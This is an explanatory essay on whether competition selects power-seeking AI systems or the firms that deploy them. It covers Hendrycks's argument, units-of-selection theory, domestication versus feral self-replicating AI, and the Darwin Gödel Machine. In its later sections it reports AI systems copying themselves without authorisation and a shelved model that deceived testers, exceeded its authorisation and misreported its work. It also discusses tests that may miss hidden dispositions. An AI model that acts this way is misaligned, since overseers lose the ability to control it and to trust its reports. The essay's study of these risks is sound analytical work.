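# Whether competition selects AI systems or the people and firms that deploy them

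## The claim that competition favours power-seeking AI, and the terms needed to test it

In competitive selection, some variants of a thing last longer or multiply more than others because of how they fare in competition. Some writers on AI safety argue that this process will shape artificial intelligence and favour systems that gather resources and influence for themselves. They borrow the reasoning from evolutionary biology, where organisms compete and the winners' offspring inherit the traits that made them win. At present, however, firms choose which AI systems to use, customers and investors make some firms grow and others shrink, and the profits belong to people. The dispute is over whether competition still favours power-seeking systems under these conditions.

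In an invented example, a company runs two warehouses and gives each one an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, to order supplies. Each agent has 10,000 dollars a month and usually spends 9,000. Agent R (for "return") sends the remaining 1,000 back to the finance department, while agent K (for "keep") holds it for later orders. In the ninth month, a supplier clears its stock at a steep discount. K buys some with the 8,000 dollars it has saved. R asks finance for extra money, but the approval arrives after the sale has ended. At the end of the year, K's warehouse has earned more, so the company shuts R down and replaces it with a second copy of K.

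The company could be said to have selected K, K's instructions, the habit of keeping money, or simply having cash at the right moment. The gain seems to have gone to the company, which owns both the earnings and the account in which K held its reserve. Saying that competition has favoured a resource-hoarding AI describes the year accurately enough, but settles almost nothing about what was selected or who gained.

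### Hendrycks's argument

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gives the fullest statement of the claim in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, even if some developers build unselfish ones, because other developers will build agents that outcompete the unselfish ones.

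He bases the first premise on three conditions that the geneticist Richard Lewontin drew from Darwin. The conditions in *The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) are that individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behaviour; that the different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates; and that parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations. In shorter versions, these are variation, differential fitness and heredity. Because the conditions don't involve genes, people have applied them to languages, car designs and political parties.

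Hendrycks argues that AI meets each of them. Buyers want different agents for different work, so there will be many kinds at once. Developers build new systems out of old ones, and even when they train a system from scratch they reuse the architectures, data and training environments that worked before. Some systems also spread further than others, because a supplier keeps improving a product that sells, and competitors imitate it. He uses "fitness" to mean the degree to which an AI system propagates.

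The two purchasing agents meet the conditions as well, and one can work out the size of the change. Hendrycks appeals to an equation that George Price published in 1970 and that contains no reference to biology. In its simplest form, where copies are exact, it reads

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z is the value of a trait, w is the number of copies a variant leaves, and the bars mark averages. Keeping money scores 1 and returning it scores 0. K leaves two copies, including the original, and R leaves none. The average number of copies is then 1, the covariance is 0.5, and the average value of the trait rises from 0.5 to 1 in one step. The result is the same whatever made K succeed and whoever got the money. If Lewontin's conditions hold, a population will change, but predicting which traits will spread requires knowing the environment.

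So the argument depends heavily on the second premise, about selfishness. Hendrycks calls an organism selfish if it tends to raise the chance of its own information propagating, often at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. A male lion that kills another male's cubs so that their mother will mate with him sooner is selfish in this sense, and so, often, is an AI system that automates a task and leaves a person without a job. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, describes selfish traits as those that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. Its examples include AI systems that help people build more intelligent but less interpretable successors. This definition is so wide that an AI system can satisfy it merely by being useful to one person in a way that leaves another worse off.

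Hendrycks gives several reasons for expecting selection to push in this direction. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told never to break it, and will sometimes do better. An agent that a firm finds awkward to switch off will outlast one that it can switch off easily. Selection would also favour power-seeking, because an agent with more influence and resources will be better at accomplishing its creator's goals, and its success will lead to wider adoption. That last step fits K closely. He also doubts that the mechanisms that make animals cooperate would protect people. Reciprocity lasts only as long as humans have something to offer in return, favouritism toward kin would lead AI systems to favour one another, and groups made up only of AI systems would come to outperform mixed ones.

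He hedges more than the title of his paper suggests. He calls his main scenario speculative and treats the intensity of the evolutionary pressure as the open question. In an appendix, he also separates selfishness from power-seeking. An agent that hoards everything for itself may do worse than one that spends its resources on creating other agents to help it, and he notes that elephants evolve to be smaller and less powerful where they have no predators. So by his own account, the claim that competition favours *power-seeking* AI needs an argument about the particular environment as well as the general argument about selfishness.

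Critics have mostly challenged the step after the three conditions rather than the conditions themselves. *The Selfish Machine*, a reply that likens AI development to the domestication of animals, accepts that AI systems vary, descend from one another and succeed unequally, but says that Hendrycks "takes a leap" when he infers from this that they will become selfish and dominant creatures. The debate was still going on in May 2026, when Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* conceded that AI systems reproducing without human supervision could gravely endanger human societies.

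### Companies compete, and the traits turn up in software

In his abstract, Hendrycks places the competition "among corporations and militaries" and expects it to produce AI agents that take over people's jobs, use deception and accumulate power. He therefore attributes these traits to the AI agents rather than to the organisations that are competing.

The same thing happens in *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI*, the short version Hendrycks (2023) wrote for TIME magazine. He imagines a chief executive who lets an AI assistant draft emails, then manage the whole inbox, then control the bank accounts, because businesses that restrict their use of AI are falling behind. He also warns of amoral competition among AIs, but his example is a business that outperforms its more principled rivals by stealing trade secrets or deceiving regulators, so the firm is both the wrongdoer and the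 beneficiary.

This need not be a mistake. If firms that use a certain agent grow, or if other firms copy them, competition among firms spreads the agent. Hendrycks expects corporations with less capable designs to copy more capable ones. To the objection that people are doing the choosing, he replies that a firm under pressure picks whatever keeps it competitive, so its nominal power to choose matters little. He sees no use in separating artificial selection from natural selection.

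That answer addresses how free the choice is, but not what the choice rewards. A company whose rivals force it to adopt the most profitable purchasing agent is still adopting it for the company's profit. An agent that wins the contract by cheating suppliers on its employer's behalf harms the suppliers. One that wins it while secretly draining its employer's account harms the employer, which has good reason to get rid of the agent if it finds out. Both agents are "deceptive" and both "gain resources", so a description that uses only those terms doesn't distinguish between them.

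The argument that competition between firms favours power-seeking AI requires three things to be true. First, a firm's success must lead to more copies of the AI agent it uses. Second, some property of the agent must have helped cause that success. Third, that property must be a tendency to gather power for the AI system rather than for the firm. Hendrycks describes scenarios in which each of these could hold. At one point he skips to the conclusion and writes of an arms race whose winner would be no government or corporation "but rather the AIs themselves".

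### Four questions inside "unit of selection"

Biologists were confused in much the same way for decades. They argued over whether the "unit of selection" was the gene, the organism or the whole group, and they often meant different things by the phrase. The philosopher of biology Elisabeth Lloyd separated four questions in this debate in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005), and kept all four in her 2024 revision. They are what passes on its structure in copying, what succeeds or fails in the environment, who benefits, and what carries the adaptation that results. Her opening example is a herd of deer in which the faster animals escape predators and leave more young.

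*Replicators* pass on their structure directly when they replicate. In the herd, these are the genes rather than the deer, since no fawn is a copy of its mother. For AI, the replicator could be a model's weights (the numbers set in training, which determine how the model responds), a system prompt (the standing instructions a firm gives the model), a training recipe or a business routine. Which of these multiplied in the invented company depends on how K and R differed. If both ran on the same rented model and differed only in their instructions, the contest didn't favour the model, because both agents used the same weights. A line of text about unspent money spread instead. If a competitor then hears of the result and tells its human buyers to carry their budgets over from month to month, the replicator is a business routine, and it can spread without any AI system.

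The deer itself, which is what wolves catch, is an *interactor*. This is the philosopher David Hull's term for an entity that interacts with its environment as a cohesive whole, in a way that makes some replicators multiply more than others. In *Individuality and adaptation across levels of selection*, Gould and Lloyd (1999) say that interactors, not replicators, are the causal units of selection, and they consider this a major clarification of Darwinian theory. In the company's trial, the interactors were the two agents, since their results decided which one the company would copy. If the company had instead used K everywhere from the start and outgrown a competitor that used R, the company would have been the interactor, and its prices, staff and location would all have affected the outcome along with K.

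Lloyd distinguishes two meanings of *beneficiary*. One is the long-term survivor of the process, which may be a lineage (a line of descent) or, for Richard Dawkins, a gene. The other is whatever gains by acquiring adaptations. Neither involves money, so a discussion of commerce also needs the ordinary meaning, the party that ends up with the proceeds. K's lineage, the line of systems that the company copies from K, has survived, and R's has ended. K benefits from this much as a best-selling car design benefits from its sales. The earnings went to the company, which is K's principal, the body that K acts for and that has the right to the proceeds. Someone who says that K "won" may mean that its lineage survived or that it received the earnings, but only the first is true.

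The remaining question is what bears the trait that selection has produced. Lloyd calls this bearer the manifestor of the adaptation, and she points out that "adaptation" also has two meanings. In the first, selection only changes the proportions of existing traits, as when dark peppered moths became more common in industrial surroundings. In the second, selection accumulates over many rounds, as it did in Darwin's finches until they had beaks outside the range of their ancestors, shaped for particular foods. K resembles the moths, because somebody had written "keep the remainder" into its instructions before the trial, and the trial made that instruction more common. A case like the finches would require many rounds in which the company kept the best earner each time and versions of K appeared with ways of holding on to funds that nobody had designed. The more alarming warnings about AI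 describe something of this second kind, which one contest between two ready-made candidates cannot produce.

The bearer of the trait need not be the agent, either. One could describe the successful trait as the company's practice of leaving its purchasing staff, human or artificial, with cash in hand when prices fall. Lloyd says that the most common error in reading work on interactors is to assume that an entity on which selection acts must also have an adaptation at its own level. The dispute over group selection, the idea that selection acts on whole groups, was partly about this distinction. One side was asking whether groups succeed and fail as wholes, while the other was asking whether groups evolve traits that serve the group. In 1987 the biologist John Maynard Smith acknowledged that the two sides had meant different things by the phrase. By the same reasoning, we cannot infer from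 competition between firms whether the resulting trait belongs to the firm, to its AI systems or to the way it manages them.

In the deer example, the answers all concern the same animal, which escapes, has the quick legs and carries the genes for them. Hendrycks's conclusion requires the same to be true of AI. The AI system's information has to propagate, and the system itself has to gain and to bear the acquisitive trait, while the competition driving this takes place largely among firms. In the purchasing example, the answers differ, because a text file replicates, an agent or a firm succeeds, and the company takes the money.

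### Selection of a thing and selection for a property

Even with all four answers, one can still misidentify the property that made the difference. In *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, the philosopher Elliott Sober (2008) distinguishes selection *for* a trait from selection *of* a trait. There is selection for a trait when having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better. There is selection of a trait when the individuals that have it are fitter on average than those that lack it, whatever the reason.

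He first explained the difference in 1984 using his young son's toy, in a passage reproduced in the blog post *Is Hodges' model a selection machine?* (2017). The toy is a closed cylinder holding a stack of discs with holes in them, the largest holes at the top and smaller ones further down. Shaking the cylinder sorts balls of different sizes by level, with the smallest at the bottom. If all the smallest balls are green, there is selection of green balls but no selection for greenness, because a small red ball would have dropped just as far. *From Toys to Games* gives the biological counterpart, a pair of linked traits that evolve together although only one of them helped the organism to survive.

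The philosopher Jerry Fodor doubted that a theory of natural selection could use this distinction, since two traits that always occur together will always have the same record of success. Sober answers that there is still a fact about which trait caused the success. Even if every round marble in a batch is red, a sieve with round holes sorts by shape, and we can tell this from how the sieve works. He thinks the same is true in nature, where biologists have good evidence that pests underwent selection for resistance to DDT.

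An experimenter could run the same test on the invented company by giving R a line of credit that finance approves within the hour, while R still returns whatever it does not spend. If R then earns as much as K, the company had selected for ready access to cash, and keeping money was a correlated trait, meaning one that spread because it accompanied the trait on which success depended. K's designers might also have given it a better price forecast, in which case the reserve may have contributed little. Even if keeping the money was the cause, that would not show whether K has an acquisitive disposition, meaning a stable tendency to gain and hold resources beyond what the task requires, or merely followed an instruction that suited a job with occasional sales.

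Hendrycks's own precise statement of the conditions for natural selection requires this kind of evidence. Following *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007), he requires that a trait vary together with the amount of information individuals leave behind, partly because the trait itself plays a causal role. The evidence must therefore show that holding many resources helped make AI systems successful, not only that successful systems hold many resources.

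A correlated trait can still do harm. The green balls do end up at the bottom, and a company that copies K for its price forecasts will fill its warehouses with agents that keep money. But the distinction changes what to expect and how to fix the problem. If keeping money only accompanied the cause of K's success, a designer can remove it without losing revenue, whereas if it was the cause, every firm that removes it will lose revenue and feel some pressure to put it back.

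To judge the claim, we therefore first need to establish who decides which AI systems people copy, whether those systems or firms bear the consequences of success and failure, and who owns and controls the proceeds. We can then ask how choosing systems for revenue affects their dispositions, how long human choice can restrain those dispositions, and whether "AI power-seeking" is the right name for what competition has selected.

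## Find out who decides which AI systems are copied

Different people or firms can keep, copy or drop a commercial AI system at each stage between its training and its withdrawal. In the invented purchasing trial, the company decided to replace agent R with a second copy of agent K. Its supplier decided which models to offer and when to withdraw them, and other firms decided whether to borrow K's instructions, each for its own reasons.

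### From training run to retirement

The developer makes the earliest decisions about which systems are copied. Training adjusts a model's weights over weeks or months, and engineers save copies, called checkpoints, as it proceeds. They compare checkpoints, and whole training runs, by their scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), their behavior in safety tests and their running costs, then continue from the ones they prefer. Sometimes they build the next model from existing weights, and sometimes they start with fresh weights but reuse the data and methods that worked before.

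Release is a separate decision, usually made by senior managers, who also consider sales, rivals' launch dates and how regulators will react. Customers then choose among the models on offer. A firm that adopts a hosted model, which runs on the developer's computers, sends requests and pays for answers but never receives the weights. Its business leads the developer to run the same weights on more machines and helps pay for a similar successor, so customers influence what the developer copies.

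Prompts spread more easily, because an employee can paste a successful one into a new project, change a line and post the result online for strangers to copy. Agent templates, which bundle instructions with tools and settings, spread in the same way. Weights spread almost as easily once a developer publishes them for download, as the makers of open-weight models do. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model, train it further on their own data, merge it with another model or attach an adapter (a small set of extra weights that changes its behaviour).

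When a developer shuts down a hosted model, even satisfied customers have to switch to something else. Nobody can shut down an open-weight model this way, because other people have their own copies.

| Stage | What people copy or drop | Who decides | Usual criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run and checkpoint | Weights, training recipe | The developer's researchers | Benchmark scores, conduct in tests, cost |
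| Release | A finished model version | The developer's managers, within the law | Expected sales, safety results, rivals' timing |
| Adoption | Running copies of a hosted model | Customers, through what they buy | Quality of work, price, convenience |
| Prompts and templates | Instructions, tools, settings | Staff, consultants, hobbyists | Visible results, popularity |
| Open weights | Weights, adapters, merged models | Anyone who downloads them | Whatever that person wants |
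| Retirement | A hosted model, or one holder's copy | The developer, or each holder | Running cost, a better replacement, safety |

Different decision-makers can keep or drop different parts of an AI system. Suppose the supplier of the invented company's model retires it to save on computing costs. The company wants to keep K because the agent earned well, so it pastes K's instructions into the replacement model and continues to use the prompt without the old weights.

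Tracing who decides which AI systems are copied would take records that few outsiders can see. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that developers of high-impact agents keep lineage records covering system prompts, memory states, tool libraries, adapters, merged models, reward models (which score a system's outputs during training) and the configuration in which each agent runs. Records of a model's weights alone would not be enough, because a developer could freeze the weights and still have an agent that changes from month to month through its memory and tools.

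### Control of reproduction

Nearly every entry in the table's third column is a person or a firm. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich base their reply to Hendrycks, *The Selfish Machine*, on this fact. They argue that meeting Lewontin's three conditions tells us little, because the conditions are minimal and very different processes can meet them.

To show how different, they use a framework from Peter Godfrey-Smith's book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009). Godfrey-Smith compares evolving populations on several measures, including how faithfully members copy themselves, how far success depends on a member's own features rather than on luck, and whether small changes tend to produce small differences in success. Populations that score high are paradigm cases of Darwinian evolution. Marginal cases include empires, which grow at different rates without clearly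 reproducing, and most computer viruses, which multiply but do not mutate.

AI development looks like a marginal case of natural selection in several ways. In organisms, new variants come largely from copying errors and the shuffling of genes. After proofreading and repair, cells with a nucleus generally make no more than one error per ten billion base pairs in each generation, but over many generations that provides enough variation for evolution. Computers also copy files almost perfectly, but engineers deliberately change AI systems between versions, often substantially. Inheritance also differs, because an animal gets its genes from its parents, whereas a developer can take an idea from a competitor's model and use it in its own. Boudry and Friederich think that when lineages mix like this, natural selection "loses traction".

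They give the most weight to direction by intelligent agents. Designers can direct variation by making changes they expect to help, and guide selection by deciding what to keep. Lewontin's conditions don't mention either, so a population can evolve by his definition with or without such direction.

The obvious precedent for choosing which AI systems are copied is the breeding of plants and animals. Biologists usually call a population domesticated when humans control its reproduction. Animals that escape and choose their own mates have gone feral. By this test, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich regard present AI systems as thoroughly domesticated, since people decide which ones to develop, approve and sell. In their example, GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and leaving slightly altered copies of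 itself.

Hendrycks sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection. Boudry and Friederich agree that this difference does not affect whether evolution occurs, but they say it is decisive for forecasting which traits will spread. Breeders made many kinds of dog meek by killing aggressive animals or keeping them from breeding. For the individual dog, this selection was as harsh as any in the wild. Breeders of fighting dogs selected just as harshly and produced aggressive dogs. Which traits spread therefore depends on what the breeder rewards, not on how severe the competition is. If the invented company had scored its agents on how promptly they returned unspent money, the same trial would have eliminated K.

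The two philosophers warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", and the dogs also show why. An army that breeds AI systems for lethality controls their reproduction completely, just as a kennel owner controls the breeding of American Bully XLs, some of which have attacked their owners.

The argument is weaker where it credits the selectors with foresight. Charles Darwin, whom Boudry and Friederich cite, distinguished methodical selection, in which a breeder has a goal in mind, from unconscious selection, in which people simply favour certain animals and change the breed without meaning to. The invented company selected K's thrift unconsciously. It controlled which agents were copied, but it chose the one that earned more and never considered the trait it was spreading. People who control copying could select against a harmful disposition, but whether they do depends on what they measure.

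### Competing firms, aircraft and reactors

Hendrycks argues that rivalry may also leave people with foresight little room to act on it. Boudry and Friederich grant that firms acting separately can produce an outcome that none of them intended, but they answer with examples of two industries in which firms or states competed over a dangerous technology and made it safer.

Flying became much safer while airlines fought for market share. This improvement is attributed to better engineering, national and international regulation, and passengers who avoided airlines with bad records. After a bomb destroyed a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988, the airline's security failures led to expensive settlements that helped bankrupt it. Nuclear power also became one of the safest energy sources, measured by deaths per unit of energy, including deaths from accidents. Early critics had predicted that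 providers racing to build cheap reactors would lower safety standards, but some analysts now think the industry's regulators were too strict.

Boudry and Friederich conclude that competition need not erode safety, provided that consumer preferences, regulation and liability law set the competitive pressures. Their argument depends mostly on that condition. Governments licensed aircraft and reactors and investigated their failures, so we can't learn from either history what competition alone would have done. Air passengers also had an unusually direct interest in safety, since a crash could kill them. A company whose purchasing agent cheats suppliers has no such interest in the agent's honesty, and nothing in the record of aviation suggests that the company would look for a more honest one.

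The comparison also concerns accidents, while Hendrycks's claim is about dispositions, such as a tendency to gather resources, that an airliner or a reactor cannot acquire. The history of airliners and reactors is some evidence against the claim that competing firms will neglect danger, but we can learn little from it about which dispositions those firms will produce in an agent that makes decisions.

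Boudry and Friederich themselves discuss two further differences between nuclear reactors and AI systems. Nuclear regulators can concentrate on a few known failures, such as a loss of coolant, while a general-purpose AI system could do harm in too many ways to list beforehand. They reply that wide use also exposes a system to many kinds of test, each adding its own selection pressure, and that none of this gives selfish systems an advantage. Engineers also understand reactors far better than they understand the inside of a large AI model. Boudry and Friederich respond that breeders worked for millennia without knowing about genes, though the results were sometimes harmful, as when a dormant gene became active and made potato varieties poisonous. The potatoes support their view that selecting without understanding the mechanism still differs from blind selection, but they also show that it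 can produce dangerous results.

### Breeders, ecosystems and the question of many selectors

*Evolvable AI*, a 2026 paper in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS) by the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, disputes the domestication analogy. It discusses AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. It distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment.

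Their standard example of an ecosystem is Tierra, a computer world whose digital organisms copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Nobody tells the organisms what counts as success. Such populations have produced parasites, parasites that live on other parasites, and arms races between them. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry accepts the distinction and says it is the same one he and Friederich had drawn between domesticated and feral. He also quotes and answers the trio's objections to his position, and he later condensed his answers into a letter to PNAS, "Domesticated, not feral".

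Müller and his co-authors object that Boudry assumes central control. They argue that where weights and templates are free to copy, users, hobbyists and competitors all shape what survives, which "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry replies that husbandry usually had no central programme either. Thousands of farmers and dog owners produced medieval crops and breeds through separate and often unconscious choices. He adds that if selectors have different tastes, AI systems should be less likely to all converge on one type, such as a power-hungry one.

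He is right that "many people are selecting" doesn't imply "nobody is selecting." People often make this mistake, and it makes them overlook those whose aims would explain the outcome. His point about diversity is weaker. Dog owners wanted hounds, terriers and lapdogs, but most firms that buy a purchasing agent want lower costs, and ten thousand selectors who all reward the same thing may get much the same result as one.

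The scientists' objection is still partly right, because when control is dispersed, nobody can stop a variant everywhere if it turns out to be dangerous. Each person who downloads an open-weight model chooses what happens to one copy and cannot recall the others. This is why the three scientists want reproduction to stay under central human control, which must be "absolute and complete" according to a press release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Nobody can meet that standard for weights that thousands of people have already downloaded.

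A related objection is that a developer may select for docility, but the people who use the model afterwards may select for something else. Social platforms may favour whatever keeps users engaged, spammers whatever gets past filters, and attackers whatever breaks into computers. According to Müller and his co-authors, this later selection can reintroduce the "selfish" traits that the developer had removed. Boudry does not dispute that this happens, but he compares it to the tobacco industry, where people pursuing profit caused enormous harm by designing cigarettes to be as addictive as possible.

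The two sides, then, mostly agree on the facts but differ in practice on where to intervene. A government can punish spammers or hold their suppliers liable if the danger comes from spammers' choices. But if the danger comes from a process that nobody directs, there is nobody to deter, and only restrictions on copying would help.

### A coding agent that rewrites itself

Both sides have applied their distinction to the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang and colleagues described in 2025. This system keeps an archive of coding agents, which are programs that write and repair software. It picks one, has a large language model (an AI system that generates text and code) produce a modified version, and tests that version on benchmarks. Versions that do well enough go into the archive, where they can be picked and modified later. Because the agents are software, an agent that gets better at coding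 can also get better at producing the next version.

Müller and his co-authors see this as one of several techniques that are "edging closer" to an ecosystem. The search is open-ended, and the system improves its own ability to improve itself. Boudry looks instead at how agents are selected to reproduce. Selection depends mainly on their scores on SWE-bench, a set of software bug-fixing tasks, and Polyglot, a collection of programming exercises. People chose both benchmarks, and no agent reproduces outside the experiment.

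The scientists describe where new variants come from, while Boudry describes who sets the standard for keeping them. Boudry has the better case if the test is who controls reproduction, because people wrote the rule and can end the run. But people now contribute very little to each choice. The program applies the rule by itself, so an agent that passed a benchmark through a trick the researchers would dislike could still go into the archive.

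The invented company could set up something similar by letting K rewrite its own instructions every month and automatically keeping whichever version earned the most. K could then adapt cumulatively, as Darwin's finches did, but remain completely domesticated, because finance would set the criterion and could stop the process at any time. A reader who hears that an AI system "evolved" a trait should therefore still ask who wrote the scoring rule. The Darwin Gödel Machine would move towards the ecosystem scenario if its agents could alter their own benchmarks, or obtain computing power and keep running after the researchers ended the experiment.

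### Systems that copy themselves

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would probably come to resist anyone who tried to switch them off if they went feral, meaning that they copied themselves without supervision, varied, and competed over many generations for money and computing time. Boudry and Friederich cannot rule out that a rogue actor will set up such a contest or that somebody will start one by accident. But they add a point that many warnings omit, which is that a highly intelligent system that escaped human control might plan its successors as deliberately as an engineer would. Blind selection would therefore not necessarily follow if human selection ended.

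The sharpest disagreement is over how near this is. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which they made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in the host computer. They say these abilities did not come from evolution but open the way to an ecosystem.

A lasting feral population would need the ability to copy itself, somewhere to run, a way to pay for or steal that computing, and differences between copies that later copies inherit. Rana and Singh propose a checklist based on these conditions. A regulator would check whether an agent can create new instances of itself, whether its prompts, memories or code persist, whether something alters them, whether rewards or markets favour some versions over others, and whether the agent has access to browsers, cloud computers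 or similar resources. Rana and Singh also propose firm limits, including that no agent may acquire cloud computing on its own or deploy itself unsupervised. The checklist helps distinguish feral agents from agents that have only escaped control over their actions, since the two are often confused. An agent that breaks into another company's servers is feral only if it also leaves copies that keep running and multiplying without anybody deciding that they should.

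Boudry expects that some AI systems will eventually go feral, and he accepts the scientists' warning that imperfect attempts at eradication would spare the copies best able to evade them, as antibiotics spare resistant bacteria. He doubts that this would be catastrophic, because hackers and antivirus firms have fought a similar arms race for decades without either side winning for good, and parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. He admits that early humans were an exception, since they drove many large animals to extinction, but he answers that domesticated AI would oppose feral AI. That answer depends on the domesticated systems remaining both capable and loyal, which his critics doubt.

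Both sides nevertheless want to ban the release of self-replicating agents, but they differ on how much further to go. Müller and his co-authors appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay action against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, objects that the principle tends to leave out what society loses by holding a technology back, and he blames it for deaths from air pollution that nuclear power would have prevented. He accepts that a risk of true catastrophe might justify an exception, but he is not convinced that the experts who fear such a catastrophe understand what it takes for a system to have goals.

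### What human selectors can detect

Even if people keep control of reproduction throughout, the result may not be what they wanted. Assuming otherwise is as common a mistake as the one about many selectors. Müller and his co-authors give two reasons to expect a disappointing result.

The first is that farmers bred animals and plants for traits such as coat colour or the taste of milk, which didn't affect whether the farmer stayed in charge. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, the trait that gives humans their advantage. Boudry answers that chess programs have far surpassed the best human players without becoming harder to control. The example shows that ability can grow without any urge to dominate. But a chess program can only choose moves, however strong it becomes. An agent with access to email, a bank account and a command line can do more damage as it becomes more able,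 even if its aims stay the same.

The other reason is that people will have to judge complex systems by their behaviour, since they cannot read a system's dispositions from its weights. Müller and colleagues call such evaluation "phenotypic", after the biologist's word for an organism's observable traits, and say that it limits the search for rare catastrophic failures. A little arithmetic with invented figures shows the problem. If an agent does something disastrous once in a million tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks has about a 1 per cent chance of revealing it:

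1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 0.01

If the same agent does ten million tasks a day, a disaster that happens once in a million tasks will happen about ten times a day. Boudry replies that all breeders judged by appearances until very recently. That is true, but a flaw in one dog was limited to that dog and its descendants, whereas every copy of a model's weights has the flaw from the first day.

A system might also behave well in tests because it has worked out what the testers want. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich call this objection nearly circular, because a system must already be selfish before it has anything to hide. This reply successfully defends their thesis about natural selection, but it is less reassuring to developers, who have to worry about hidden dispositions from any source, including accidents of training. Boudry thinks that apparent deception in language models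 mostly reflects the human stories in their training data, and that developers retrain their models when they notice it.

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. A Reuters story carried by CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, attributes the decision to internal tests in which the model deceived more than its predecessor and at times failed to disclose accurately what it had or had not done. It also continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe. In the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, says the model had improved on "model laziness" but fell short on staying within its authorisation and on how it reported its work.

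Here a developer rejected a model because of how it behaved, shortly before a conference at which it usually presents new products. Boudry and Friederich predicted such decisions, and this one counts against the view that competition has already made them impossible. The case also shows that human selection is not reliable in itself, since people directed every stage of the model's training and still produced something they did not want. They caught it because the faults were frequent enough to appear in tests.

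The model Jain described became more willing to work and less willing to stop at its limits, which is consistent with the trade-off between usefulness and controllability that Müller and colleagues also warn about. One model can't establish that trade-off, and OpenAI had reported a change in the opposite direction a few weeks earlier. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would exceed its permitted scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, went beyond the authorised target in 48 per cent of cases, and the more capable GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI sells these models and produced both the test and the figures, but the results suggest that a developer can select for restraint and greater ability at the same time if it measures both.

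Cancelling a release also doesn't necessarily end a model's lineage, because its developer can reuse its weights, data or training methods in later models. Jain says that OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company too, but that it sets an "extremely high bar" for those it ships to users. About seven weeks after the cancellation, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises as the company's new frontier model for the hardest projects. ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6.2 Astra」発表* reports that, according to OpenAI, Astra was its first public model to reach "High" in the company's evaluation of self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research.

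## Separate selection among AI systems from selection among firms

In selection by firms, a firm decides which AI systems to keep, copy or drop, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and later released GPT-6.2. Selection among firms happens when some firms grow while others shrink or close, which makes the AI systems they use more or less common. For example, customers and investors decide whether OpenAI grows or shrinks relative to its competitors. Both processes affect which AI systems are in use, but they can favour different traits.

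The invented company selected between AI systems when it replaced agent R, which returns unspent money, with a second copy of agent K, which keeps it. If K's cheap purchases then let the company undercut a competitor, win its customers and open four more warehouses with a copy of K in each, selection among firms has also spread K. The two processes can instead work against each other. Many finance departments would prefer R because it returns money they can use elsewhere, even in an industry where the firms that grow are those that use K.

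### How economists came to treat markets as a selection process

Economists often assume that firms maximise profit, although managers rarely know which decision would do that. Armen Alchian argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) that economists do not need this assumption, because profitable firms survive and firms that keep making losses close, whether or not anyone planned well. In his illustration, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on randomly chosen roads, and only one road has petrol stations. Anyone who knows which road that is can predict where people will still be driving.

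Alchian matched each element of the biological theory to one in business: mutation to innovation, heredity to imitation, and natural selection to profit. Managers who see a competitor succeed copy whatever seems to explain the success. Some copy it badly and find something better by accident.

But a market can only favour a profitable way of working if firms keep working that way. If the survivors changed their methods at random every year, last year's bankruptcies would have no bearing on this year's methods. In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter explained this continuity by describing a firm's behaviour as a set of routines, meaning regular ways of doing things such as ordering stock, hiring staff or setting prices. Routines play the part of genes in their theory. A firm whose routines earn money expands, so those routines account for more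 of the industry. A firm that is losing money looks for new routines, by experimenting or by imitating a competitor. A firm can therefore acquire a routine during its life and pass it on, which an animal cannot do with its genes.

In *The Firm as an Interactor* (2004), Geoffrey Hodgson and Thorbjørn Knudsen treat routines and employees' habits as the replicators and the firm as the interactor, because the firm interacts with its environment as a single unit. A bank that refuses the firm a loan puts all of the firm's routines at risk. An excellent ordering system can disappear because the sales department bankrupted the company.

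### An AI model as a routine

On this account, K's instructions and the model K runs on are two of the company's hundreds of routines. In *From Firms to Computation*, Harré (2025) also likens routines to genes, but adds that routines operate within governance structures that people designed.

When competitors can easily copy a routine, it spreads quickly, but copying also removes the differences between firms and so weakens selection among them for that routine. If every warehouse company rents the same model and gives it the same instructions, the agents cannot explain why some companies grow faster than others. Competitive pressure may have driven each company to adopt the agent, but the agent can reach all of them without any company growing or closing.

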